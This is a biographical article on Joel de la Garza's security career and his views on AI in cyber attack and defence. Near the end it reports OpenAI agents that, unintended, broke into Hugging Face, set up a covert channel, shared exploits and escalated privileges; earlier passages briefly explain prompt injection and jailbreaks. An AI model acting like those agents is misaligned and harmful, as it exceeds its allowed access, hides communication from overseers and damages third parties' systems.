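# Joel de la Garza: from Citigroup and Box security chief to Andreessen Horowitz partner

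## What did Joel de la Garza do before he became an investor?

Before he became an investor, Joel de la Garza spent about two decades in computer security, mostly at Deutsche Bank, Citigroup and the cloud storage company Box. He is now a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, where he invests in companies that sell security products. People in the industry read him on AI partly because of his security background and partly because of the people he works with. In *Securing the Black Box* (De la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), he discussed how large language models affect security with people who ran security at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He now talks a lot about AI systems that can find a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and write an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw) before anyone has installed the patch (the update that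 fixes it). He also talks about AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions, such as running code or using other software, as well as produce text.

De la Garza used to be a chief security officer (CSO), also called a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security. *The Chief Security Officer In (and Out of) a Crisis* (de la Garza, Sullivan and Rush, 2020) describes how the job has changed from looking after servers on the company's own premises to protecting data in the cloud and working more closely with the board. In Material Security's *The Wartime CISO* (2022), an interview with the head of a security company, de la Garza said that the CISO ends up with any risk that has no other obvious owner.

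Almost everything public about de la Garza's career comes from him or from organisations with a reason to present him well. The two fullest accounts are a16z's *Joel de la Garza*, his employer's biography of him, and The Alumni Society's *Joel de la Garza*, a 2017 profile that quotes him at length. They agree on the outline of his career but differ on several details.

### Stanford, Securify and Deutsche Bank

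De la Garza grew up in McAllen, Texas, and studied computer science at Stanford. According to a16z, he also studied German there, and The Alumni Society says he took courses at Princeton as well. Neither source mentions a degree.

The Alumni Society lists Securify first among his jobs, with the title of security services manager but no dates or duties. His a16z biography doesn't name Securify but mentions "assorted security startups" that he founded or worked at, so Securify may be one of those.

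He was global head of incident management at Deutsche Bank, where a16z says he "ran incident response", the work of containing, investigating and recovering from a security breach. The Network Search's *Joel De La Garza*, a page on a professional profile site, dates the job to 2002–2006 but links it to a venture capital firm called DB Capital Ventures. That looks like a database matching error, so the dates may be unreliable too. They do fit his one public recollection of the bank. He told Material Security that Deutsche Bank spent heavily on business continuity (plans for keeping a company running through a disaster) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When the SARS epidemic came, he said, every large multinational had a pandemic plan and was stockpiling masks and Tamiflu.

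### Two jobs at Citigroup

He moved to Citigroup in 2007 according to a16z, or in 2006 according to The Network Search. The Alumni Society lists two posts there. He was first head of security architecture and engineering for the global consumer business, responsible for all of the unit's information security technology, which covered more than 150,000 employees and hundreds of millions of customer accounts. He then became director of cyber intelligence, where he identified emerging threats, worked out tactical and strategic responses to them, and managed security incidents. This second post combined incident response, which he knew from Deutsche Bank, with threat intelligence, which is information from public and restricted sources about who may attack an organisation and how.

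The a16z biography gives him one title for the whole of 2007 to 2013, global head of Threat Management and Cyber Intelligence. The two versions are probably compatible, since the title closely matches the later post and short biographies often apply a person's last title to their whole stay. But someone who read only a16z's version would think he spent all six years on intelligence work, when he spent an unknown part of them on engineering.

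The introduction to *Securing the Black Box*, where a16z calls him a former chief security officer of both Box and Citigroup, is harder to defend. Neither of the fuller accounts supports the Citigroup title, and other people held the bank's top security jobs. American Banker's *Promontory Hires Citi Security Chief Joe Petro* describes a former Secret Service agent who joined in 1993 to oversee fraud prevention, investigations and security, and stayed for 20 years. That period covers nearly all of de la Garza's time at the bank. Charles Blauner was Citi's global head of information security, according to IntSights (2020), which announced his appointment as an adviser but did not date his years in the post. Most likely, someone carelessly shortened de la Garza's job history. Five years earlier, a16z was more exact in its introduction to de la Garza, Lusthaus and Winarsky (2019), in *The Business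 of Cybercrime*, which calls him a former CSO of Box and head of Citigroup's Cyber Intelligence Center.

According to a16z, the intelligence centre he built was the first outside the "defense industrial base" (the companies that supply the military) to combine open and closed sources. The wording implies that defence contractors had done this earlier.

The centre existed, and people with no stake in his reputation have described its work. SC Magazine's *Citigroup report reveals poor disclosure track record at law firms*, which followed a 2015 New York Times story, covers an internal report in which the centre warned bank employees about attacks on the networks and websites of big law firms. One example was a 2012 attack in which intruders allegedly compromised the website of the firm Fried Frank to spread malware. The centre also dealt with people outside the bank. RSA Conference's *Colin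 Wetherill*, a speaker's note, describes a former London police officer who joined Citi in 2013 and handled its contacts with other banks, law enforcement and government bodies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By the time of IAPP's *James Katavolos*, a similar note on a later manager, the centre had staff in the United States, Europe and Asia.

All of this evidence dates from the end of de la Garza's time at Citigroup or later, so it confirms that the centre existed but not how it began. The Alumni Society's list of his duties is consistent with his having run such a centre, but its profile, though otherwise generous to him, does not mention that he founded one. a16z is the only source for the claim that the centre was the "first". PYMNTS's *Banks Take Military Approach To Cybersecurity* counted at least a dozen "fusion centers" at financial companies by 2018, including Citigroup and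 Wells Fargo. Citigroup may well have been early, but a 2018 count cannot show which company was first, so the claim is best treated as a16z's own.

### Box, from February 2013

Box, founded in 2005, stores and shares files for businesses over the internet. By 2017 it had more than 41 million users and 74,000 business customers, including 59 percent of the Fortune 500. At the time, de la Garza oversaw security for the whole company, and he told The Alumni Society that the US Department of Defense constantly reviewed it.

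Andreessen Horowitz says he joined Box "post Series B" and stayed until after its stock market listing. "Post Series B" is literally true, but it makes him sound like an earlier employee than he was. Start-ups raise money in lettered rounds, so the phrase suggests a young company that had just closed its second large one. Lev-Ram (2011), in *Cloud storage startup Box.net scores $48 million in funding*, reported the close of Box's Series D in February 2011, two years before he arrived, and Xconomy's *Box Lands $62,400,000 Series D Financing* records a further instalment. Blackbird's *Box*, which reconstructs the company's fundraising from its stock market filing, counts eight rounds in seven and a half years. Andreessen Horowitz invested in both Series D instalments, so it had backed Box before he worked there.

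The other half of the claim fits the known dates. In March 2014, thirteen months after de la Garza started, Box announced that it had filed for a public offering. Box's *Draft Registration Statement #3* (2014) still left the number of shares blank. He was still running security at Box in November 2017.

Sources give him different titles over that period. News reports from March 2016 call him CISO. The Alumni Society's 2017 profile calls him vice president of operations security, but he signed an article published that spring as chief security officer. He was CISO again that November, when he spoke at an a16z event alongside people from Yubico and Google. The conversation was released in *The State of Security* (de la Garza, Ehrensvärd and colleagues, 2018). The speakers' list for Box's undated webinar, *A CISO, CIO, and Compliance Officer Grab Coffee*, also gives his title as CISO. CSO and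 CISO name much the same job, and people seem to have used them interchangeably, so the differences shouldn't be read as promotions and demotions. Vice president may simply have been his formal rank.

The date he took charge of security at Box is uncertain. Two months after he arrived, Box hired Justin Somaini, a former CISO of Yahoo, as chief trust officer. In CRN's *Box Brings In Former Symantec, Yahoo Execs To Ramp Up Security, Trust*, Somaini spoke of meeting customers and working their concerns into the company's security strategy. So de la Garza may not have started as Box's most senior security executive, and the earliest firm date for him in that post is March 2016.

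He left Box in 2018. By January 2019 a16z was introducing him as an operating partner, and at about the same time Box announced his successor in *Welcoming our new Chief Information Security Officer, Lakshmi Hanspal!*. He came "directly" from Box, according to the episode note for a16z's *Security's Past, Present, and Future*.

### What he argued at Box

De la Garza gave his fullest account of the job to the news site ZDNet in Sydney in March 2017. CDSA's *Balancing Innovation, Security a Constant Fight for Box's Cyber Head* reproduces the main passages; CDSA is a trade association that works to protect film, television and other media content. He said his biggest daily problem was meeting the requirements of highly regulated industries "without completely destroying innovation in your company". Box wanted banks and government agencies as customers, and they require long lists of controls.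 Each control takes some time or freedom away from the engineers who build the product.

In the Spring 2017 issue of the *M&E Journal*, a media industry magazine, de la Garza called Box's security programme the "Tao of Zero", after the Chinese classic the *Tao Te Ching*. One of its principles was zero tolerance for bad user experience. He argued that security measures tend to make software more annoying, and that annoyed employees turn to "shadow IT", tools that the company has not approved and cannot monitor. A strict control can therefore leave a company less safe. His remedy was to make the secure way the only way, and then make it as easy to use as possible.

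He also told ZDNet that security was improving and credited much of this to the cloud, because standards and regulations now required more of providers. A year earlier, Clancy (2016), in *Security Fears Drive Big Companies to Cloud, Box CEO Says*, had reported much the same sales pitch from Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, who said security fears had once kept big companies away from cloud storage but were now driving them towards it. De la Garza had an obvious interest in promoting the cloud, but he seems to have believed what he said, since a16z still lists the move to the cloud among his reasons for optimism.

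At an industry summit one December, he spoke more frankly to media companies about the problems with Box's move to the cloud. CDSA reported him saying that Box had first thought of cloud security as a matter of moving everything in its data centres to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. That proved wrong, he said, because the cloud brought different kinds of risk. A cloud customer runs its programs in buildings it does not control, under administrators it does not employ, and possibly on the same infrastructure as a criminal syndicate. He called leaving the old model "a very expensive lesson" and said Box had made a couple of mistakes. He added that cloud providers differ in what they can do, and urged companies to examine the controls each one offers. Together, the talk and the interview suggest he thought the cloud could be safer for a company that rebuilt its defences for it, which is a more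 careful position than the slogan.

De la Garza proposed zero trust as the principle for that rebuilding. In an older network, machines inside the perimeter trust each other, so an intruder who steals one employee's password or laptop can move from machine to machine, gaining privileges and lasting access. Under zero trust, a company removes that automatic trust and secures every device as if it were on the open internet. De la Garza didn't claim to have invented the idea, which he dated to the mid-1990s. He paired it with "zero knowledge", by which he meant that Box should know nothing about the contents of its customers' files. He thought encrypting the storage layer was useful for this, but that encrypting at the application level was more important.

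De la Garza sided with Apple in 2016, when the FBI wanted the company's help to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Box planned to join Google, Facebook and others in a brief supporting Apple's refusal. De la Garza made the technical case in a post on Box's blog, which Daring Fireball's *Box Chief Information Security Officer's Perspective on Apple and the FBI* (2016) quotes at length. He wrote that even well-built systems have bugs, which usually do little damage because the systems have several layers of protection. A backdoor removes some of those layers, he said, so even a very basic bug could be catastrophic. In another passage, which appears in MacSurfer's *Box CISO on Apple case*, he argued that any backdoor is as likely to help criminals as the people pursuing them.

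His argument about layers is sound as engineering. But he moved quickly from a request about one phone to a backdoor into the iPhone in general, and whether his argument settled the case depends on that step. No court resolved that point in the San Bernardino case, because the proceedings ended once the FBI got the data without Apple's help, as Silicon UK reported.

In a profile by The Alumni Society from these years, de la Garza said that "Security is a feature, not a product," referring to the duties of software makers. If cars caught fire as often as software does, he said, most car company chiefs would be in prison for life. He expected stricter regulation and predicted that the move to the cloud would make service providers liable for failures. He didn't explain why, but presumably it is because a company that runs software on its own machines shares the blame when something goes wrong,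 while a cloud provider both writes the software and operates it. Box was a cloud provider, so his prediction implied more legal exposure for his own employer. He gave no date for the change, and how much responsibility cloud vendors should bear for breaches was still one of the questions on the programme when he and Joe Sullivan, then CSO of Cloudflare, spoke at a16z's summit in November 2019.

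## What does he do at Andreessen Horowitz?

De la Garza helps Andreessen Horowitz choose security companies to invest in, works with them afterwards, and talks about security on the firm's podcasts. He started there as an operating partner, someone who advises a venture capital firm and its companies but doesn't usually choose the investments.

### From adviser to investor

Zonebourse, a financial data site, gives the only exact start date, 1 April 2018. That fits his departure from Box the same year, but the site cites no source, so the exact day is less certain than the year.

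An a16z author page calls him an operating partner and lists his episode about the SolarWinds attack, so he still had that job after the attack came to light in December 2020. *Securing the Software Supply Chain with LLMs* (Aboukhadijeh, de la Garza and Harris, 2024) introduces him as a "partner" in May 2024, so he must have changed jobs in between. He is now on the infrastructure team, which backs AI models, developer tools, cloud services and security products. a16z's *About Us* puts the team's share of the firm's latest fundraising at $1.7 billion.

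His job as an adviser made him a public commentator. At the a16z summit in November 2019, he and Joe Sullivan discussed how a security chief prepares for a crisis, from red-teaming (having people attack your own systems to find weaknesses) to deciding what to tell the public. Sullivan had run security at Facebook and Uber, and the introduction to the episode by de la Garza and colleagues acknowledges that Sullivan was still caught up in a crisis over a hack at Uber. The firm released the recording on 29 April 2020.

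The SolarWinds episode, *Anatomy of a Hack*, covered a software supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software and got in when customers installed them. De la Garza spoke with Steven Adair, whose company Volexity investigates intrusions, and Sonal Chokshi, who then ran a16z's podcast. The firm's index page on security, *Security*, still features the Sullivan conversation and another de la Garza episode, on ransomware.

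### The companies he works with

De la Garza shares most of this work with Zane Lackey, a former security chief of Etsy and co-founder of the security company Signal Sciences. Casado (2022), in *Zane Lackey*, announced Lackey's arrival as a general partner in March 2022. It is hard to say which investments are de la Garza's own, because his biography says only that he "works closely with" certain companies, and one of them, Socket, credits Lackey with leading its funding round. Martin Casado, who heads the infrastructure team, told Dotan (2026), in *A16z's Martin Casado*, that individual investors claiming deals is "a historical relic", and that he couldn't think of one of his almost 200 deals in which other people weren't instrumental.

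The biography names six companies:

- **Adaptive Security** trains employees by sending them simulated attacks, including cloned voices and fake text messages.
- **Doppel** looks for impersonation, phishing and disinformation aimed at its customers.
- **Socket** checks open source packages, the free components from which developers build most software, for malware and other warning signs.
- **Truffle Security** finds passwords and access keys that developers have accidentally left exposed.
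- **Lumos** manages which employees can use which applications.
- **Eclypsium** checks the firmware underneath a computer's operating system for flaws and tampering.

At Eclypsium, Zonebourse lists him as a board observer, who attends board meetings without a vote, and at Truffle as an adviser.

The firm usually explains an investment in a short post. These posts give its clearest reasons for investing, though they are also sales documents. Lackey (2023), in *Investing in Socket*, argued that existing tools only looked for publicly known vulnerabilities, while attackers were hiding new malware in packages that companies trusted. His best-known example was SolarWinds. a16z led that round, in which Socket raised $20 million, and also led a $14 million round that Doppel (2024) announced in January 2024.

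In *Investing in Adaptive Security*, a post dated 2 April, Lackey, de la Garza and Aubakirova (2025) argued that annual compliance courses and generic phishing tests don't prepare people for an attacker who can launch thousands of convincing fake colleagues. They also liked the founders, Brian Long and Andrew Jones, who had already built a marketing company with more than 8,000 business customers. Adaptive Security's *We’ve Raised $43M from a16z & the OpenAI Startup Fund* describes the deal as OpenAI's first investment in a cybersecurity company.

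His later investments follow the spread of AI agents. Keycard gives agents identities and controls what they can reach. De la Garza wrote the post on it with Lackey, Aubakirova and Yoko Li. *Zane Lackey*, a page on the investor database Signal, dates the seed round to October 2025. Neo keeps an inventory of the agents running inside a company, monitors them and enforces rules on what they do. *Neo exits stealth with $100M from a16z and Bessemer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo had raised $100 million from a16z, Bessemer and others when it came out of stealth on 20 July 2026.

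*Investing in Neo* (Lackey and de la Garza, 2026) gives the most detailed reasoning of the set. It divides the protection of laptops and other devices into generations. Antivirus programs compared files with a list of known malware. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which came next, watched how programs behaved. Both assumed that a person clicks and a program runs. An agent now acts with its user's own privileges, so a security tool may be unable to tell the agent from the user. Lackey and de la Garza say that this breaks every control built on the old assumption, including zero trust, the principle de la Garza recommended when he was at Box. They add that established vendors would have to rebuild their products from scratch to fix the problem. That may be right, but they offer no evidence, and a16z led Neo's seed round.

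Doxx.net, which a16z spells doxxnet, sells private networks that people and their AI agents can set up and control. Kerner (2026), in *Startup doxx.net hands the network controls to AI*, reported a $38 million round led by a16z that October. The founder, Barrett Lyon, said AI runs the network because he couldn't manage it alone. On its page *Agentic Defined Network*, the company promises "Nothing to log. Nothing to know", which is close to the "zero knowledge" de la Garza wanted at Box.

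Unlike the others, First Person Labs isn't obviously a security business. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes a company that wants to fit AI models more closely to individual users. a16z credits its post on the company to de la Garza and Casado. The company could still fit de la Garza's biography, which gives his field as information security "and other chaos adjacent businesses".

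### A test for security products

In September 2025, de la Garza and two colleagues published *Breaking the Cybersecurity Kill Chain with AI* (Aubakirova, de la Garza and Lackey, 2025). They suggest judging such products by which stage of an attack they disrupt and how much faster they help defenders stop it.

The stages come from the cyber kill chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted from a military idea in 2011. The standard version has seven. An attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the means of attack (weaponisation) and sends it (delivery). The attack takes effect (exploitation), and the attacker gains a lasting foothold (installation), directs the attack from outside (command and control) and finally steals or destroys what they came for (actions on objectives). Defenders can break the sequence at any stage, and they suffer less damage the earlier they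 do so.

Practitioners call the first successful compromise "boom". Prevention happens before it, or "left of boom". After it, or "right of boom", defenders contain the intruder by spotting movement from machine to machine, cutting the link to the attacker's servers and removing the foothold.

Suppose a criminal wants to divert a manufacturer's payments to its suppliers. The criminal finds the name of an accounts clerk, registers a web address that looks like a supplier's, builds a fake login page there and emails the clerk a link. "Boom" is the moment the clerk types in a password. The criminal then logs in as the clerk, sets up a rule that hides incoming replies, moves from the mailbox into the payments system and changes a supplier's bank details.

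Both Doppel and Adaptive could sell the manufacturer "phishing protection". Doppel would act at weaponisation, by finding the lookalike address, perhaps before any email goes out. Adaptive would act between delivery and exploitation, when a clerk who has practised on fake attacks doesn't type in the password. A manufacturer that had one would still have a use for the other. Neither would help much once the criminal had logged in, and the manufacturer would then need a tool that detected the strange login and the new mailbox rule.

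This is why Aubakirova and colleagues distrust product categories. Security companies label themselves with acronyms such as EDR, SIEM and CNAPP, which the three say "describe markets, not attack stages". Two start-ups with the same label may therefore think they are rivals when they stop different parts of an attack. The three recommend that investors, too, use the kill chain to see which companies actually compete.

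They also think the categories are temporary. In the 2000s companies bought firewalls, intrusion detection, web filters and other network defences separately. Then custom chips became fast enough to inspect all the traffic as it passed, and vendors combined the tools into one product, the next-generation firewall. Antivirus and related tools similarly merged into EDR. They expect AI to cause the next merger, because a language model can analyse different kinds of evidence together. An odd login, an unusual request for a web address and a sudden gain in privileges may each look harmless, but a system that analyses all three can detect an intrusion. Companies would then have less reason to buy a separate tool for each source of evidence. They think vendors will have to rebuild their products around AI to get this benefit, rather than just add AI features to old ones.

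The prediction is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that start-ups at different stages complement each other. If AI merges their tools, they will become competitors. This may already be happening among a16z's companies. Doppel now invites customers of KnowBe4, a large seller of phishing training, to switch, which suggests that Doppel has moved into Adaptive's business.

De la Garza doesn't always follow his own advice about categories either. Five months before the article, he and the same two colleagues praised Adaptive for "creating an entirely new category". Ten months after it, in the Neo post, he and Lackey wrote admiringly of "category-defining companies". Neither post places the product on the kill chain. The reason is probably commercial, since an investor wants to know what a product stops, as a buyer does, but also wants to own the leader of a market before the market has a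 name. Readers can expect the firm's investment posts to use the kind of label that the article warns against.

The kill chain is a useful test for buyers because it forces vendors to be specific. But Aubakirova and colleagues, who mention accuracy and effort, say little about price and nothing about whether employees will tolerate the product. At Box, de la Garza had argued that annoying controls drive people to unapproved tools, so by that standard a product could pass the kill chain test and still leave a company worse off.

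Some problems involve no intruder. A badly configured agent can delete a database without any reconnaissance or delivery, and Neo's product is partly meant to address such negligence. Supply chain attacks fit the stages poorly for a different reason. The victim's own routine installation delivers the attack and often triggers the exploit too, so several stages merge into one. De la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey also wrote about a case of this kind in *Et Tu, Agent?* (2026).

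Attackers can also get in through a security product. Socket reports that attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, in March 2026 and used the credentials they stole for a chain of further attacks. Merging many tools into one platform would make that platform a more valuable target, a risk the article doesn't account for.

The article's biggest weakness is its evidence. It says every product should be shown to "measurably" break attacks sooner, but it doesn't show this for AI-based products, either as a group or individually. Its few figures describe the problem: security teams face thousands of alerts a day and run over 30 percent more tools than three years earlier. It describes a valuable product as one that would cut investigations from hours to minutes or seconds, but cites no trial or customer. Its case for AI is a reasonable forecast from the history of firewalls.

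### Interviewing founders the firm has funded

De la Garza often interviews founders of companies a16z has backed about dangers those companies sell protection against. His guests in *Cybersecurity's Past, Present, and AI-Driven Future* (McPeak, Tian and colleagues, 2024) included the heads of Doppel, Socket and Lumos. Socket's founder, Feross Aboukhadijeh, returned for *How to Vibe Code Securely* (Aboukhadijeh and de la Garza, 2025), where part of the advice was to vet the packages that AI coding tools bring in, a service Socket sells. In a later episode on AI-powered hacking, a16z paired de la Garza with Aboukhadijeh and Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security. They discussed supply chain attacks and leaked credentials, the two companies' specialities, among other topics.

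Andreessen Horowitz had already invested in Material Security when the company interviewed de la Garza for *The Wartime CISO*.

Heer (2026), in *Pangram Announces a Round of Fundraising Led by Andreessen Horowitz*, raised a wider objection to the firm, complaining that the same investors profit from AI and from the remedies for the problems it creates. Pangram detects AI-generated text, and de la Garza has no known connection with it. But the complaint fits Adaptive at least as well, since OpenAI's fund was among those that invested in its defence against AI impersonators.

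The firm is open about this. In its investment posts, it states that it has put money in. In the notice under the kill chain article, it says that some information comes from portfolio companies (those in which a16z has invested) and that it hasn't independently verified that information, and it links to a list of investments. This disclosure is proper but general, and a podcast listener is unlikely to check the list.

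De la Garza is also more credible than most investors because he ran the kind of team that buys these products. He may well fund companies because he already believes in the danger, in which case he would say much the same in interviews without a financial stake. His experience lends more weight to his descriptions of how security teams work and what they will tolerate than to his claims about how fast AI is changing attacks or which start-up has the answer, since he left his last security job in 2018, before products built on large language models existed.

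## What has he said about AI in attack and defence?

In 2024 de la Garza hoped that AI would help defenders more than attackers, and at the end of 2025 he was still arguing that it would. In 2026 he became much more worried about how quickly AI can turn a flaw into a break-in. He states his views most clearly in two podcast conversations, from May 2024 and December 2025. In most of the other episodes he asks the questions, and a16z's notes mainly describe the topics or the guests' views, so they are better evidence of his interests than of his beliefs.

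### Forged voices, copilots and prompt injection

On 5 April 2024 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *Navigating the Impact of Generative AI on Enterprise Security* (2024), a joint interview with de la Garza and Zane Lackey that doesn't show which of them gave which answer. They put forgery first, saying that generative AI had made it easy to imitate a person's voice, image or writing style, so attackers could automate scams they used to run by hand. They said a16z faced such attacks daily, and recommended Doppel, one of the firm's investments.

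That forecast has held up, though much of the follow-up comes from people selling protection. In September 2025 de la Garza interviewed Doppel's chief executive, Kevin Tian, about deepfake fraud (scams that use AI-generated voices or video) for a16z's *When Deepfakes Steal $30M*. They discussed the "volume, velocity, variety" of attacks that trick people, and how Doppel trains reasoning models to raise fewer false alarms. a16z's list of topics also includes replacing manual cyber-intelligence services with software, which would automate some of the work de la Garza used to run at Citigroup. By this account, Doppel was limited mainly by its engineers' time rather than the cost of the models.

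In the April interview, he and Lackey were doubtful about security "copilots", AI assistants that work alongside an analyst. They thought these would be harder to build than programming assistants because security data has no standard format and the work differs between companies. They expected AI to do better at reviewing code and at investigating incidents afterwards.

They also discussed prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. They argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to deal with this themselves rather than leave it to outside vendors, because it threatened the product's existence. They compared this to the cloud, where many start-ups had hoped to act as brokers but the big providers absorbed their functions. They said it was too early to know where other security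 products would fit, because companies had not yet put language models to work, and they compared designing products that early to building a firewall before the network.

Companies have since started building the network. In a later a16z conversation, *Ian Webster & Joel de la Garza*, de la Garza said that every corporate customer he and his colleagues talked to was building something with agents. The subtitle, "Why social engineering now works on machines", suggests that the model makers hadn't solved the problem. Webster's company, Promptfoo, tests agents for security, and a16z has also funded Keycard and Neo, which control what agents can do. Outside vendors therefore now work close to a problem that de la Garza and Lackey expected the model makers to handle themselves, and some of de la Garza's own investments depend on the vendors keeping that work.

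### Why security models lack data

De la Garza appeared on three a16z podcasts about AI and security in early May 2024. In the first, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues were hopeful that language models could be a turning point for "blue teams", the people who defend a company. In the second, de la Garza and the security heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed changes in attack and defence and the misuse of models by states.

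In *How to Think About Foundation Models for Cybersecurity* (Lackey, de la Garza and Harris, 2024), de la Garza explained why it would be hard to build a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) specifically for security. Such a model needs to learn from examples of real attacks, but the companies with the most examples also have the most to lose by sharing them. He said a large organisation has 20,000 incidents a year, and probably half of them "would make a really juicy New York Times story". Companies therefore keep the data to themselves, which he blamed for the poor results of earlier machine learning products in security.

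Taken literally, his figures mean 10,000 newsworthy incidents a year at one organisation, or about 27 a day. That is hard to believe, and he gave no source. His underlying point is more plausible, and he had managed incidents at two large banks. Citigroup's intelligence centre later made a similar complaint about law firms.

The argument works better as an explanation of why the older products failed than as a forecast. StationLM's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code* (2025) transcribes a later conversation between de la Garza and Matt Knight, who ran security at OpenAI for five years. Knight described two tests from the summer of 2022, when GPT-4 was about half trained. In one test, he said, his team gave the model some of OpenAI's own logs and asked whether anything needed a human's attention. The model passed over someone setting up a web server and flagged a reverse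 shell, a connection that lets an outsider control a machine. In the other, he said, the team gave it more than 60,000 leaked messages from a criminal group, written in Russian shorthand, and it identified the group's targets and methods.

Neither test required anyone to pool secret incident data. De la Garza wondered whether GPT-4 had learned from published descriptions of incidents, and Knight thought its general knowledge was part of the answer. A general model had therefore got around some of the data shortage almost two years before de la Garza described the problem. These were informal trials by staff who Knight said were "just playing with it", so they don't show how well the model would have handled everything a large company records. Data on undisclosed incidents might still improve a specialised product, and de la Garza and Lackey had said in April that established vendors might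 have an advantage because they already hold large datasets.

### The case for open models

In the same May podcast, de la Garza said that the infrastructure needed to run AI models was a painful constraint. He expected what he calls "open source" models, which anyone can download and run, to help people work around it. He compared this to the dispute between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich, and said he was happy to bet on innovation over scarcity.

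Ehrlich, a biologist, had warned that a growing population would run short of resources. Simon, an economist, thought that shortages push people to find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 they bet on the prices of five metals over the next ten years. Adjusted for inflation, the prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon.

The comparison is reasonable as an argument about computing costs. A way it might work had already come up in the April interview: if small models can match large ones at specialised tasks, companies need less computing power. But de la Garza said the bet is "always" that innovation gets around scarcity. Simon won his bet over a single decade, and metal prices have risen sharply in other decades.

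The bigger problem is that metals are a poor comparison for a technology attackers can use. Cheaper copper is good for nearly everyone who buys it, and Simon and Ehrlich had no reason to ask what buyers wanted it for. A cheaper and better AI model may help attackers as much as defenders. Simon's win supports de la Garza's prediction of more innovation, but it can't show which side will gain more from it.

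Companies also can't cut off someone who has downloaded an open model and runs it privately. Knight told de la Garza that OpenAI and Microsoft had found users linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and removed them from OpenAI's service. De la Garza joked in reply to such reports that it was a "huge win" for American labs if foreign adversaries preferred their technology to their own countries' models. That preference may not last. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, expects states to turn open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons by training them further, though he thinks AI has favoured defenders so far.

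De la Garza had looked at another drawback in February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model. He interviewed three founders separately for *What DeepSeek Means for Cybersecurity* (Long, Ayrey and colleagues, 2025). Webster discussed the model's own weaknesses, including possible backdoors, censorship, and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security traced many of the problems with AI-written code to how developers had trained the underlying models. Brian Long of Adaptive Security talked about deepfakes. The episode's summary is optimistic that defensive agents will eventually make things safer. Webster's points matter most for the open-model argument, because a company that downloads a free model also takes on the job of checking it, which de la Garza had left out of his 2024 case.

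### Why he thought defenders would gain more

By December 2025 de la Garza thought that AI security tools were starting to work. He told Knight that his test about two years earlier had been whether they could find new zero-days (flaws with no patch yet) in code that experts had already checked thoroughly. Early tools had found fairly simple errors in web applications, which might only mean that the models were matching patterns from known flaws. Aardvark, an AI agent built by Knight's team, had now found a memory corruption bug in OpenSSH, remote login software that security researchers have studied for decades.

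As Knight described it, Aardvark reads a body of code and writes a threat model, which sets out what the software has to protect. It then looks for flaws by reading the code and running tests, as a human researcher would. When it finds a flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to confirm that the flaw is real. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, then writes a patch, which Aardvark scans before a person sees the result.

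The confirmation step fits de la Garza's remark in the same conversation that AI was solving problems roughly in the order in which machines can check the answers. A program can test whether a bug makes software crash, but it is much harder to test whether an odd login at 3 a.m. came from an intruder or a tired employee. This is a better explanation than the lack of standard data for the April 2024 forecast, which was optimistic about code review and doubtful about copilots. His zero-day test is also sensible, because a model can't pass it by memorising old flaws. But Knight was describing his own product, and a buyer can't tell from a single impressive bug how many others the tool missed.

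They also argued about who benefits. De la Garza pointed out that attackers can try as often as they can afford to and need to succeed only once. An attack that works one time in a thousand has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent tries, which supports his point. Knight answered that defenders can now run the same searches, and that they don't have to be perfect because they can still throw an intruder out. The leaked messages supported that second point, since they showed the criminals losing access as the companies they had broken into found them.

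De la Garza's own reason for expecting defenders to gain more was that good ones are hard to hire, and AI should be most valuable where people are scarcest. He said that a company hiring someone to test its systems by attacking them gets hundreds of applications, but a search for a really good defender turns up about three. He mentioned 3.5 million unfilled security jobs in the United States, but immediately added that the number must be inflated. That figure is the usual estimate for the whole world. He hoped that a small dental practice would one day be as well protected as an investment bank.

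The hiring argument is good and comes from experience. But defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do and still suffer more break-ins, if attackers gain enough. Aardvark's patches also go first to whoever maintains the code, and everyone else who uses the software still has to install the update.

### Models that can break in

In 2026 his podcasts turned to AI models that exploit flaws as well as find them. a16z said his episode with Ayrey and Feross Aboukhadijeh of Socket was about this, and that the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it was shrinking. The episode also covered why the easiest route for an autonomous system may be the most dangerous. For instance, an agent that finds a leaked password may not need to exploit a flaw.

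That July, it became public that AI agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), OpenAI's researchers told a security conference in August that over several weeks the agents had found vulnerabilities, set up a covert channel to communicate, shared exploits and coordinated attacks that gave them greater privileges and access to internet-connected systems. OpenAI hadn't intended any of this. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

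This is strong evidence that models can do what the podcast described, but weaker evidence about criminal use, because the agents belonged to a leading AI company and no criminal was directing them.

At the same conference, De la Garza discussed the breach with Max Pollard of Cotool and Nick Warner of Neo in an episode called *How Do You Defend Against AI That Can Hack?*. In its announcement, a16z (2026) said the breach had shown that "defenders have to ask models the same questions attackers do". For example, someone investigating a break-in may need a model to explain a piece of attack code. A model trained to refuse such requests can't easily distinguish the investigator from an attacker, who could also claim to be investigating a break-in.

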